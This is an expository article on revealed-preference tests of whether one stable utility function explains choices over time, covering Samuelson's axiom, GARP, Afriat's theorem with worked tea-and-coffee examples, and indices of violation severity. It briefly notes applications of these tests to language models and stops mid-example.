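# Revealed-preference tests of whether one stable utility function explains choices over time

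## What does it mean for one utility function to explain choices made at different times?

A revealed-preference test checks whether a record of choices, made at different times and under different constraints, could all have come from one unchanging set of preferences. The record has to list what the chooser took each time and what else was available. Economists devised the tests for shoppers, whose options depend on prices and budgets, and most of the vocabulary still comes from shopping. Researchers have since run the same tests on language models. The mathematics is the same whether the chooser is a person, a household or a program.

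Someone who buys less butter this year than last may like it less, or its price may have risen. A change in behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence that preferences have changed. Revealed-preference tests use records of prices and spending to check whether a single set of preferences could explain the purchases in both years.

### Preference and utility

In economics, a preference is a ranking of options. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) require this ranking to be complete and transitive in their survey of the field, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C.

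A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options between which the chooser is indifferent. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the scores 3, 2 and 1 describe that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −5.

Utility once meant an amount of felt pleasure. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces this meaning to the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons and other founders of modern consumer theory used it. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists stopped treating utility as pleasure, or as an amount of anything, and used it only to rank options.

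So saying that a chooser's utility function has changed is meaningful only if the order of at least two options has changed. A chooser who comes to care twice as much about everything will still rank the options in the same order and keep making the same choices, so no revealed-preference test could detect the difference. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) estimate how British tastes for tobacco shifted. To get a single answer, they have to fix an arbitrary starting level and scale for utility, because otherwise infinitely many sets of utility numbers would fit the same purchases equally well.

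### Bundles, budgets and rationalising

A bundle is a list of quantities of goods. If the goods are tea and coffee, the bundle (2, 4) is two packets of tea and four of coffee. At prices (1, 2), a packet of tea costs 1 and a packet of coffee costs 2, so this bundle costs 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. A budget is the set of all bundles the chooser could afford with a given amount to spend at given prices. With 10 to spend at prices (1, 2), the budget contains (2, 4), (10, 0) and every other bundle that costs 10 or less, such as (4, 2), which costs 8. The standard theory allows fractions of a packet.

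A utility function rationalises a set of choices if, on every occasion, the chosen bundle scores at least as high as everything else that was affordable. In symbols, let *x*ₜ be the bundle chosen at time *t* and *p*ₜ the prices at that time, and write *p*ₜ · *y* for the cost of a bundle *y* at those prices. Then *U* rationalises the choices if, for every *t* and every *y*,

*p*ₜ · *y* ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ implies *U*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *U*(*y*).

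The prices and the chosen bundle are indexed by date, but the assumption of stability requires the same function *U* to explain the choice in every period.

Saying that a utility function rationalises a person's choices describes the pattern of those choices and leaves open how the person made them. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, a study of Danish households' shopping, Crawford and Pless (2026) remark that even a perfectly consistent consumer does not consciously maximise utility. Such a consumer buys as if they did.

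### Samuelson's proposal

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. He complained that although economists had discredited utility as a psychological quantity, even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists now described consumers by the rates at which they would swap one good for another, and made assumptions about how those rates varied. But if nobody can know utility by introspection, he argued, it is hard to see how anybody can know the swapping rates that way either.

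Samuelson's approach infers a consumer's preferences from purchases, which, unlike feelings, can be observed. If a consumer buys bundle A when bundle B was affordable, the approach takes this as evidence that the consumer prefers A to B, and economists say that A is revealed preferred to B. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, one use he had in mind was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. If the old bundle is still affordable after prices change and the consumer buys something else, economists can infer, without measuring satisfaction, that the new bundle is at least as good as the old one by the consumer's own ranking.

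To infer a buyer's preferences from a purchase, we need to know which options she rejected as well as what she bought. If we know only that a woman bought an orange, we learn very little about how she ranks fruit.

Explaining choices made at different times with one utility function also requires a consistency rule, since otherwise each new purchase could replace the preference revealed by the last one. Samuelson's rule is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, if a consumer's choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, no choice at some other time should reveal a preference for *y* over *x*. Later economists extended the rule to chains of choices, which led to the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), the condition that modern tests check.

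### Why the theory needs one more assumption

Under the definition of rationalising as it stands, a constant utility function rationalises every possible set of purchases, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out. If a utility function gives every bundle a score of 7, for example, then whatever the chooser bought scored at least as high as the alternatives. Someone who is indifferent between all bundles can pick anything at any time without inconsistency, so the hypothesis that people maximise some utility function rules out nothing on its own.

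The usual remedy is to assume local non-satiation, which means that within any neighbourhood of any bundle, however small, there is another bundle that the chooser strictly prefers. The assumption doesn't require that more of every good be welcome. Someone who dislikes coffee can satisfy it, as long as a little more tea would always be an improvement. But it does exclude a chooser who has reached the point of having enough of everything.

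The assumption lets us treat leftover money as evidence about preferences. For example, a chooser who spends 10 on bundle A when bundle B costs 8 could have bought B and had 2 left over.

1. Since B leaves 2 unspent, every bundle close enough to B was affordable too.
2. By local non-satiation, the chooser strictly prefers one of those nearby bundles, call it C, to B.
3. The chooser could have bought C and bought A, so A is at least as good as C.
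4. Hence A is strictly better than B.

If B had cost exactly 10, the argument would fail at the first step, because some bundles near B would have been unaffordable. An observer could then conclude only that A is at least as good as B, which allows for indifference. The tests therefore distinguish between rejected bundles that were strictly cheaper than the chosen one and those that cost the same.

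### A contradiction in two periods

Two purchases are enough to show how a record of choices can fail a test for one stable utility function. In period 1, tea costs 1 per packet and coffee costs 2, and the chooser buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. In period 2, tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and the same chooser buys four packets of tea and two of coffee.

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Bundle bought |
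|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Period 2, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

In period 1 the chooser spent 10 on (2, 4) when (4, 2) would have cost 8. By the argument about leftover money, any utility function that rationalises this purchase must score (2, 4) above (4, 2). In period 2 the chooser spent 10 on (4, 2) when (2, 4) would have cost 8, so the same function would also have to score (4, 2) above (2, 4). These rankings contradict each other, so no single utility function can rationalise both purchases.

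A chooser with fixed preferences will often buy different things when prices change. Suppose that utility is the quantity of tea multiplied by the quantity of coffee, and that the chooser has 10 to spend each time. When tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, the best purchase is 5 units of tea and 2.5 of coffee. When the prices are swapped, the best purchase is 2.5 units of tea and 5 of coffee, although the utility function is the same. These choices are consistent because each bundle would have cost 12.5 at the other period's prices, which is more than the chooser had, so the chooser never turned down either one. In the failing record, the chooser could both times have bought the other bundle for less than they spent, but didn't.

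Each purchase in the table can be explained on its own. For period 1, let utility be tea plus twice the coffee. A bundle's utility then equals its cost at that period's prices, so (2, 4) has utility 10 and no affordable bundle has more. For period 2, let utility be twice the tea plus the coffee. No affordable bundle then has higher utility than (4, 2), for the same reason. Both functions satisfy local non-satiation. Setting utility equal to cost works for any single purchase at any prices, so one observation can never fail the test, and neither can any number of observations if each date may have its own utility function.

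### Two hypotheses in one test

A revealed-preference test on choices made at different times jointly tests whether the chooser maximises a utility function on each occasion and whether that function stays the same across occasions. Adams and colleagues write that classical revealed-preference methods apply only when preferences are stable.

Some economists have thought this a fatal weakness. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard accepted inferring people's preferences from their actions but objected to assuming that those preferences last. An action reveals something about a person's ranking at the moment of acting. Holding contradictory rankings at one moment may be irrational, but ranking things differently a year later is not. This seems logically right, so a failed test does not show that anyone is irrational. It is less clear that this is a reason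 not to test. Without some link between one date and the next, the utility-equals-cost trick explains every record equally well, and the theory makes no predictions about any of them. Researchers can test stability as a hypothesis without believing it beforehand.

The stability hypothesis concerns how the chooser ranks bundles, not when the chooser ought to spend. The test therefore takes spending on each date as given and depends only on how the chooser used it. Crawford and Pless give an example adapted from earlier work by Matthew Polisson and John Quah. A consumer buys (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and later buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1). It would have been cheaper to buy the large bundle after prices fell. The choices still pass the test, because the large bundle would have cost 4 in the second period, when the consumer spent only 2. Perhaps the consumer needed the first purchase for a Thanksgiving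 dinner.

The test considers each date separately, so it assumes that the value of today's bundle does not depend on what the chooser bought before. That assumption could fail if the chooser still has plenty of coffee from last month, even though their tastes have not changed.

### Confusion or changed taste

When a record like the one in the table fails the test, there are two ways to interpret the failure. Crawford and Pless illustrate both with a single pair of purchases.

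On one reading, the chooser's tastes stayed the same, but the chooser did a poor job of satisfying them. If (4, 2) was at least as good as (2, 4), the chooser wasted money in period 1 by paying 10 when 8 would have bought something at least as good. If (2, 4) was better, the chooser wasted money in period 2. At least one of the purchases was a mistake, but the prices and quantities don't show which.

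On the other reading, the chooser's taste shifted from coffee in period 1 towards tea by period 2. The chooser bought the best available bundle for their taste each time, so they wasted no money. The two utility functions that explained the purchases separately then describe the chooser's actual tastes before and after the change.

Both accounts fit the record exactly. Crawford and Pless adopt the first for their Danish households for a practical reason. An observer can calculate wasted money from prices and spending, whereas describing changes in preferences requires some knowledge of preferences that nobody can observe. That is a good reason to prefer one measure to another, but it is not evidence that the households were confused. Adams and colleagues, who also include Ian Crawford, adopt the second account in their work on tobacco. Smokers had learned a great deal about what smoking does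 to health, so there were strong grounds for thinking that their tastes had changed. The researchers therefore treat people as competent maximisers and calculate how far their tastes must have shifted.

In each study, the reason for the interpretation came from something other than the purchases. The question from here on is when evidence, whether from more choices or from elsewhere, can distinguish a confused chooser from one whose tastes have changed.

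## How does Afriat's theorem turn this into a test?

In a record of two purchases, a contradiction is easy to spot by comparing costs. A record of twenty is harder to check, because a contradiction can run through a cycle of purchases even when no two of them conflict. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that whenever a record contains no such contradiction, some utility function rationalises it, and an observer can build one from the prices and quantities.

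### Three consistency rules

In the earlier notation, *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ, and strictly so if *x*ₛ would have cost less than the chooser spent.

Suppose *x*₁ is directly revealed preferred to *x*₂, and *x*₂ to *x*₃. Any utility function that rationalises these choices must assign *x*₁ at least as high a value as *x*₂, and *x*₂ at least as high a value as *x*₃. It must therefore assign *x*₁ at least as high a value as *x*₃, even if *x*₃ was too expensive in period 1. Economists call *x*₁ indirectly revealed preferred to *x*₃. Below, "revealed preferred" alone covers both direct and indirect cases.

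Economists use three rules to say when such comparisons are consistent:

- The weak axiom (WARP), Samuelson's rule, is about pairs of purchases: no two different bundles are directly revealed preferred to each other.
- The strong axiom (SARP) extends this to chains. If *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to a different bundle *x*ₛ, then *x*ₛ is not directly revealed preferred to *x*ₜ.
- The generalized axiom (GARP) also covers chains but tolerates ties. If *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ, then *x*ₛ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to *x*ₜ. In other words, the chooser never bought *x*ₛ when *x*ₜ would have cost less.

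Anyone with a stable ranking and a single favourite in each budget obeys the weak axiom, but at first it was unclear whether obeying the axiom was enough to guarantee such a ranking. Ville in 1946 and Houthakker in 1950 showed that one has to rule out revealed-preference cycles of every length (Peters and Wakker 1996).

The strong axiom (SARP) is slightly too strict a test of whether any stable utility function fits. Suppose tea and coffee both cost 1 a packet, and a chooser with 10 to spend buys (5, 5) one week and (4, 6) the next. Each bundle was affordable when the chooser bought the other, so the record violates both WARP and SARP. But a chooser who cares only about the total number of packets is indifferent between the two and might well buy either. The record satisfies GARP, because the bundle not bought was never strictly cheaper than the one bought. Dziewulski and colleagues explain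 that a record satisfies SARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function with a single best bundle in every budget rationalises it.

Any record that satisfies SARP also satisfies WARP and GARP, but neither WARP nor GARP implies the other. The tied purchases pass GARP and fail WARP, and a record further down passes WARP and fails GARP. Some economists use "WARP" to mean the pairwise version of GARP, which allows ties, while others call that version WGARP.

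### The theorem

Afriat stated his result using a condition called cyclical consistency. The economist Hal Varian introduced GARP in 1982 and showed that the two conditions are equivalent (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019, *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*). In Varian's form of the theorem, the following four statements are equivalent for any finite record of purchases at positive prices, so if one is true, all are.

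1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*₁, …, *u*_T and positive numbers λ₁, …, λ_T such that, for every pair of dates *s* and *t*, *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).
4. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises the record.

A utility function is increasing if a bundle with more of every good has a higher score. It is concave if any mixture of two bundles scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. For example, the bundle halfway between two others must score at least the average of their scores.

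The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. In them, *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at date *t*, and λₜ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought at that date. The expression *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) is how much more *x*ₛ would have cost than *x*ₜ at date *t*. The inequality limits how much better *x*ₛ can be than *x*ₜ to this extra cost multiplied by λₜ. If *x*ₛ were better than that, and utility were concave, the chooser would have gained by moving some of the date-*t* spending towards *x*ₛ. When *x*ₛ was cheaper, the right-hand side is negative, so *x*ₛ must be worse than *x*ₜ by at least the money it would have saved multiplied by λₜ.

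The tea and coffee record that failed earlier shows the inequalities at work. In both periods the chooser spent 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8, a difference of −2. The inequalities are then

*u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂). Both λs are positive, so the right-hand side is negative and no numbers satisfy the system. For a longer cycle, adding the inequalities also cancels the *u*s and would require 0 to be no greater than a negative number.

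The λs are there to make the utility function concave. An observer who only wants to rank the bundles in the record can use a simpler condition, which Aguiar and colleagues list alongside the others. It requires one number *V*ₜ for each date, with *V*ₜ ≥ *V*ₛ whenever *x*ₛ was affordable at date *t*, and *V*ₜ > *V*ₛ whenever *x*ₛ was strictly cheaper than *x*ₜ at date *t*'s prices. Such numbers also exist exactly when GARP holds.

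The theorem is useful as a test because each of its statements implies all the others. With many theories, data can pass a check of one implication and still fail another. But once a set of choices has passed this test, no further test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with maximising some utility function. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate language models and gives this as the main reason.

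### How the proof goes

One direction of the theorem needs only the argument about leftover money. Suppose a locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the record, but the record contains a cycle that GARP forbids. Each bundle in the cycle must have at least as much utility as the next, and at the strict step it must have more. The first bundle would then have more utility than itself, which is impossible.

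This direction depends on the chooser being able to spend leftover money on something. If tea and coffee are sold only in whole packets, at 10 for tea and 11 for coffee, a chooser with 11 to spend might buy one coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and the chooser buys one tea. Each time the other drink was cheaper by 1, so the record fails GARP. But if the chooser is indifferent between tea and coffee and the leftover 1 would buy nothing, the choices show neither a mistake nor a change in taste. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Polisson and Quah with the remedy, which is to assume that the remainder can be spent on at least one divisible good, even one that the observer never sees. A utility maximiser will then satisfy GARP again.

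The hard direction is proving that GARP guarantees the numbers exist. Dziewulski and colleagues give a short proof that works from the top of the ranking downwards. One bundle is above another if it is revealed preferred to the other but not vice versa. The bundles with nothing above them form the top level. A bundle is in the next level if the longest chain of bundles above it has one member, and so on down. They then assign the *u*s and λs level by level.

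Suppose *x*ⱼ is on a higher level than *x*ᵢ, and *u*ⱼ and λⱼ have already been chosen. Two inequalities connect the bundles. The first puts an upper limit on *u*ᵢ, so a low enough *u*ᵢ satisfies it. The second is *u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ ≤ λᵢ *p*ᵢ · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ). The bundle *x*ⱼ must have been unaffordable at date *i*, since otherwise *x*ᵢ would be revealed preferred to *x*ⱼ and could not be on a lower level. The cost difference *p*ᵢ · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) is therefore positive, and a large enough λᵢ satisfies the second inequality.

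Bundles on the same level get the same *u*, so their inequalities hold as long as none of them was strictly cheaper when the chooser bought another. If *x*ₖ was strictly cheaper than *x*ᵢ at date *i*, then *x*ᵢ is strictly revealed preferred to *x*ₖ. Because the two are on the same level, *x*ₖ must also be revealed preferred to *x*ᵢ. GARP rules out that combination, and this is the only step of the proof that uses GARP.

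With the numbers in hand, the utility function is

*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all dates *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ).

Each date contributes an expression that rises at a constant rate in every good. *U* is the smallest of these expressions, so it is continuous, increasing and concave. At *x*ₜ, date *t*'s expression equals *u*ₜ, and by the Afriat inequalities no other date's expression is lower, so *U*(*x*ₜ) = *u*ₜ. Any bundle *y* that was affordable at date *t* costs no more than *x*ₜ at that date's prices, so date *t*'s expression is at most *u*ₜ at *y*, and *U*(*y*) can be no higher. Each purchase therefore maximizes *U* among the bundles affordable at that date. Because *U* is increasing, it is also locally non-satiated, so the first statement follows.

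### Building a utility function, and then another

The prices stay the same as before, with tea at 1 and coffee at 2 in period 1 and the reverse in period 2. This time the chooser buys six packets of tea and two of coffee in period 1, and two of tea and six of coffee in period 2. Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 14, so neither choice reveals a preference for one bundle over the other. The record therefore has no cycle and passes the test.

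Both bundles are on the top level, and the recipe gives *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. For *a* packets of tea and *b* of coffee, the utility function is

*U*(*a*, *b*) = min{*a* + 2*b* − 10, 2*a* + *b* − 10}.

In period 1 every affordable bundle has *a* + 2*b* ≤ 10, so none scores above 0, and (6, 2) scores exactly 0. Likewise, (2, 6) scores 0, and no bundle affordable in period 2 scores higher. Because the two purchases have equal scores, the chooser is indifferent between them under this function.

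But we could have chosen *u*₂ = 3 instead. The Afriat inequalities require only that *u*₂ − *u*₁ lie between −4 and 4 when both λs are 1. This adds 3 to the second expression:

*U*′(*a*, *b*) = min{*a* + 2*b* − 10, 2*a* + *b* − 7}.

The bundle (6, 2) still scores 0, and nothing affordable in period 1 scores more. The bundle (2, 6) now scores 3, the highest score available in period 2. So the new function explains both purchases just as well as the old one, but it ranks the second bundle above the first. With *u*₂ = −3, the ranking would reverse.

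The two functions rank bundles differently and lead to different predictions. If both goods cost 1 and the chooser has 8 to spend, the first function predicts a purchase of (4, 4) and the second predicts (2.5, 5.5). A third purchase could distinguish between them, but infinitely many other functions would still fit the data. De Pascale and Pegon (2026), who extend Afriat's result to infinite records in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, remark that, despite the word "revealed", the utility function is "neither unique nor canonically determined" by the data.

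A chooser who valued coffee twice as much as tea in period 1, and tea twice as much as coffee in period 2, could have made exactly these purchases, because utility would then equal cost and each bundle uses up the budget. The purchases pass the test even though this chooser's tastes reversed. By Afriat's theorem, satisfying GARP shows that one unchanging utility function could have produced the choices, but not that one did.

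### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

The theorem's first statement, which assumes almost nothing about the shape of the utility function, is equivalent to its fourth, which assumes a good deal. So if any locally non-satiated utility function fits a record of purchases, a concave one does too. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016) write in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* that a concave utility function "can never be refuted based on a finite dataset".

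For example, someone who hates mixing drinks might have the utility function *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are packets of tea and coffee. This function isn't concave: ten packets of either drink score 100, but five of each score only 50. With 10 to spend, this person buys ten packets of tea at prices (1, 2) and ten of coffee at prices (2, 1). Someone with the concave utility function *a* + *b*, who only counts packets, would make the same purchases. Both spend everything on whichever drink is cheaper, even though only the first dislikes mixtures.

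The reason is that the edge of an ordinary budget is straight. An indifference curve, the line joining bundles with equal scores, may have a dent where mixtures are unattractive. A chooser facing a straight budget line will always do at least as well at one side of the dent as inside it, so one can fill in the dent with a straight segment and still explain every purchase.

Other kinds of choice can expose the dent. If the person who hates mixing chooses between only (9.5, 0) and (5, 5), and later between only (0, 9.5) and (5, 5), they will refuse (5, 5) both times. No increasing, concave utility function allows this. A concave function scores (4.75, 4.75), the bundle halfway between (9.5, 0) and (0, 9.5), at least as high as the worse of the two. An increasing function scores (5, 5) higher still, because it has more of both goods. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, work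 out the general condition under which choices from sets of any shape are consistent with a liking for mixtures. This condition is stricter than GARP for curved budgets or menus.

Choices from straight budget lines can still reveal some features of a utility function. If someone buys the same bundle at two different price ratios, as someone who only wants left and right shoes in pairs might, the choices satisfy GARP and even SARP. But as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, the indifference curve must then have a kink at that bundle, so no smooth curve can explain the choices.

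### Running the test

One way to run the test is to give the Afriat inequalities to a linear-programming solver, a standard program that finds numbers satisfying a list of linear inequalities or reports that none exist. The inequalities are linear because the prices and quantities are known, and only the *u*s and λs are not. The more usual way is to check GARP directly, in four steps:

1. Compute what every bundle would have cost at every date, and put the results in a table. The entry in row *t* and column *s* is *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ, so the diagonal shows what the chooser spent.
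2. In each row, mark every entry that is no larger than the diagonal one. A mark in row *t* and column *s* means that *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ.
3. Add the chains, by a method due to the computer scientist Stephen Warshall. Take each date *k* in turn. Wherever row *i* has a mark in column *k*, and row *k* has a mark in column *j*, put a mark in row *i*, column *j*. After one pass through all the dates, the marks show every revealed preference, direct or indirect.
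4. Look for a strict reversal. For each mark in row *t* and column *s*, check whether *x*ₜ would have cost less than the chooser spent at date *s*. If this is ever so, the record fails GARP. Otherwise it passes.

The third step takes the most computation. With *T* dates there are *T* choices for each of *i*, *j* and *k*, so the step needs about *T*³ operations. Checking the possible cycles one at a time would take far more. Ten purchases allow more than a million different cycles, and Warshall's method checks them all in about a thousand operations.

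Multiplying all prices and spending at one date by the same number doesn't change which bundles of goods the chooser could afford, so general inflation cannot make a consistent chooser fail the test. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives an equivalent version of the test that uses only relative prices and budget shares, the fractions of spending that go to each good.

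Here is a record with three goods and three periods, in which the chooser spends 7 each time.

| | Cost of (1, 2, 0) | Cost of (0, 1, 2) | Cost of (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, prices (3, 2, 2) | 7 (bought) | 6 | 8 |
| Period 2, prices (2, 3, 2) | 8 | 7 (bought) | 6 |
| Period 3, prices (2, 2, 3) | 6 | 8 | 7 (bought) |

The choices in any two of these periods are consistent. In period 1 the chooser could afford period 2's bundle but turned it down, and in period 2 the first bundle cost 8, which was over budget. The other two pairs follow the same pattern, so the record satisfies WARP.

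Apart from the diagonal, the second step marks *x*₁ over *x*₂, *x*₂ over *x*₃ and *x*₃ over *x*₁. The third step combines the first two marks to add *x*₁ over *x*₃. This new mark fails the check in the fourth step because the chooser spent 7 in period 3, when *x*₁ would have cost 6. The three purchases therefore break GARP, and no single utility function explains them. The Afriat inequalities also have no solution, because adding them around the cycle gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is impossible when every λ is positive.

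At each step of this cycle, the chooser could have saved only 1 of the 7 spent by buying the next bundle, but the savings in such cycles can be larger. Aguiar and colleagues reproduce a three-period example from Keiding and Tvede in which the chooser spends 22 each time and could have bought the next bundle for 13. Every pair of choices in that example also passes when checked on its own.

Leaving out any one of the three periods makes the remaining two consistent, so if the chooser's tastes did change, the test can't show when. It is also possible that nobody's tastes changed. Aguiar and colleagues mention households whose members disagree as one source of cyclic choices. Suppose three household members vote on these bundles two at a time. One ranks them *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ from best to worst, another *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₁, and the third *x*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂. By two votes to one, the household prefers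 *x*₁ to *x*₂, *x*₂ to *x*₃, and *x*₃ to *x*₁. The household has no stable ranking even though every member does. Cycles like this matter in practice. Aguiar and colleagues report that researchers routinely find failures of GARP in both laboratory and household data, but do not routinely find failures of its pairwise version.

### When checking pairs is enough

The example needed three goods. In 1958 Rose proved that with only two goods, any record that breaks SARP also breaks WARP, so it is enough to compare purchases two at a time. Banerjee and Murphy proved the corresponding result for GARP in 2006.

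An argument adapted from Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock's *Transitivity of preferences* shows why. We first divide each period's prices by that period's spending, so that every purchase costs 1. Suppose that three different bundles form a cycle, with *x*₁ directly revealed preferred to *x*₂, *x*₂ to *x*₃, and *x*₃ to *x*₁. With two goods, we can order the periods by the price of tea relative to coffee. A cycle has no natural starting point, so we can label the middle one period 1. Some weighted average of the prices in periods 2 and 3 then has the same price ratio as period 1, so period 1's prices equal that average, possibly scaled up or down.

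Suppose first that period 1's prices are no higher than the average of the prices in periods 2 and 3. The bundle *x*₃ costs 1 at period 3's prices and at most 1 at period 2's, because the chooser could have afforded it then. It therefore costs at most 1 at the average prices, and so at most 1 in period 1. This means *x*₁ is directly revealed preferred to *x*₃. But *x*₃ is also directly revealed preferred to *x*₁, so the pair violates WARP.

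Now suppose that period 1's prices are higher than the average. The bundle *x*₂ costs 1 at period 2's prices. If it cost more than 1 at period 3's prices, it would also cost more than 1 at the average prices, and therefore more than 1 in period 1. But we know that the chooser could afford it in period 1, so it costs at most 1 at period 3's prices, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ conflict. (If periods 1 and 2 have the same price ratio, the average may put no weight on period 3. In that case *x*₁ was affordable in period 2, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ conflict.) In a longer cycle, the same reasoning gives either a conflicting pair or a shorter cycle, so repeating it always leads to a conflicting pair.

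With three goods, there may be no suitable weighted average. In the table above, every weighted average of (2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3) has a lower price than (3, 2, 2) for the first good and a higher price for at least one of the others. Cherchye and colleagues prove that pairwise checks of WARP can replace SARP, whatever the chooser buys, if and only if any three periods include one whose prices, divided by total spending, are all at or below, or all at or above, some weighted average of the other two periods' prices, also divided by spending. This condition depends only on prices and total spending, so a researcher can check it before knowing what anyone bought.

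The condition holds quite often in practice. Cherchye and colleagues found that it held for 69.34% of 1,585 Spanish households, each with eight observations on 15 goods. For those households, checking chains of choices could not have revealed anything that checking pairs did not. In British data covering 25 years and three broad categories of spending, only 2.39% of the possible triples of years violated the condition, but one such triple is enough to allow a cycle that pairwise checks would miss. Cherchye and colleagues also show that adding one period to a record where pairs suffice can create a cycle through every period, with no shorter cycle inside it.

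## How serious is a violation, and could the test have found one?

A shopper's choices either pass GARP or fail it, and they fail whether they conflict by a penny or by half the weekly budget. A pass can be just as hard to interpret, because with some prices and budgets, any choices would have passed. Economists therefore try to measure how large a violation is and how likely the test was to find one.

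### Measuring a violation

Afriat's own measure, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), comes from making the test gradually more lenient. Choose a fraction *e* between 0 and 1, and count *x*ₜ as revealed preferred to *x*ₛ only if *x*ₛ would have cost at most that fraction of what the chooser spent:

*p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *e* (*p*ₜ · *x*ₜ).

At *e* = 1 this is the ordinary test. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count, until no contradiction is left. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the record passes.

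In the two-period tea and coffee record, the chooser spent 10 each time when the other bundle would have cost 8. At *e* = 0.9, only bundles costing 9 or less count, so the contradiction remains. It disappears when *e* falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI. In the three-period cycle, the chooser spent 7 each time when the next bundle would have cost 6, so the CCEI is 6/7, or about 0.86. When the proportional savings around a cycle differ, the smallest one determines the CCEI, because removing one comparison breaks the cycle.

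The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much an imaginary trader could earn from the inconsistency. The trader buys (4, 2) at period 1's prices and (2, 4) at period 2's prices, paying 8 for each. The chooser paid 10 for each, so the trader could resell them for a profit of 4 on sales of 20, and the index is 20%. In the three-period cycle, the trader buys three bundles for 6 each and sells them for 7 each, for an index of 3/21, or about 14%. The pump works only on someone whose tastes don't change. A chooser whose preference has changed from coffee to tea will pay to swap coffee for tea once, but won't pay to swap back.

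A long record can contain a huge number of cycles, each with its own index, and researchers usually report their mean or median. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, calculates that 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. No fast method can compute the exact mean unless P = NP, so Kader estimates it from a random sample of cycles. For 396 supermarket households that violated GARP, the estimates were close to those from an older shortcut that counts only cycles of up to four purchases. Some researchers count only pairs, which is riskier because the three-period cycle has no conflicting pair and would get an index of zero.

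The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another. Dropping any one purchase removes the violation in either example record, so the index is 1/2 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index removes individual comparisons instead of whole purchases. The cost of removing a comparison is the amount the chooser could have saved by buying the rejected bundle. The index is the lowest total cost of removing enough comparisons to break every cycle, divided by total spending. In the two-period record, removing one comparison at a cost of 2 is enough, and total spending is 20, so the index is 0.1.

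The last row of the table is a three-purchase record that Kader uses as an example. It has three overlapping cycles, and the money pump figure is the mean across them.

| Record | CCEI | Money pump | Houtman–Maks | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 0.80 | 20% | 1/2 | 10% |
| Three-period cycle | 0.86 | 14% | 2/3 | 5% |
| Kader's record | 0.78 | 19% | 2/3 | 9% |

The measures rank even these small records differently. Kader's record is worse than the two-period one by the CCEI but better by the other three measures.

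### What a score of 0.8 means

The CCEI is by far the most widely used of these measures, and *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a language model. Researchers usually read one minus the CCEI as the share of the budget the chooser wasted. Polisson and Quah (2024) defend this reading and make it exact in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. If the CCEI is 0.8, then for any well-behaved utility function, the chooser could have reached the same utility for about 20% less on at least one purchase. For some utility function, no purchase wasted noticeably more than that. The 20% therefore refers to the worst purchase, not to spending as a whole.

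Polisson and Quah think waste is the right thing to measure partly because researchers rarely see everything people buy. A shopper with a stable taste in food should want to get a given level of enjoyment from groceries as cheaply as possible, since that leaves more money for everything else.

In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) questions whether the index measures waste. He also shows that someone with less stable preferences can get a higher score than someone with more stable ones. For example, Nora and Omar each have 10 to spend on tea and coffee at prices (1, 2), and again at prices (2, 1).

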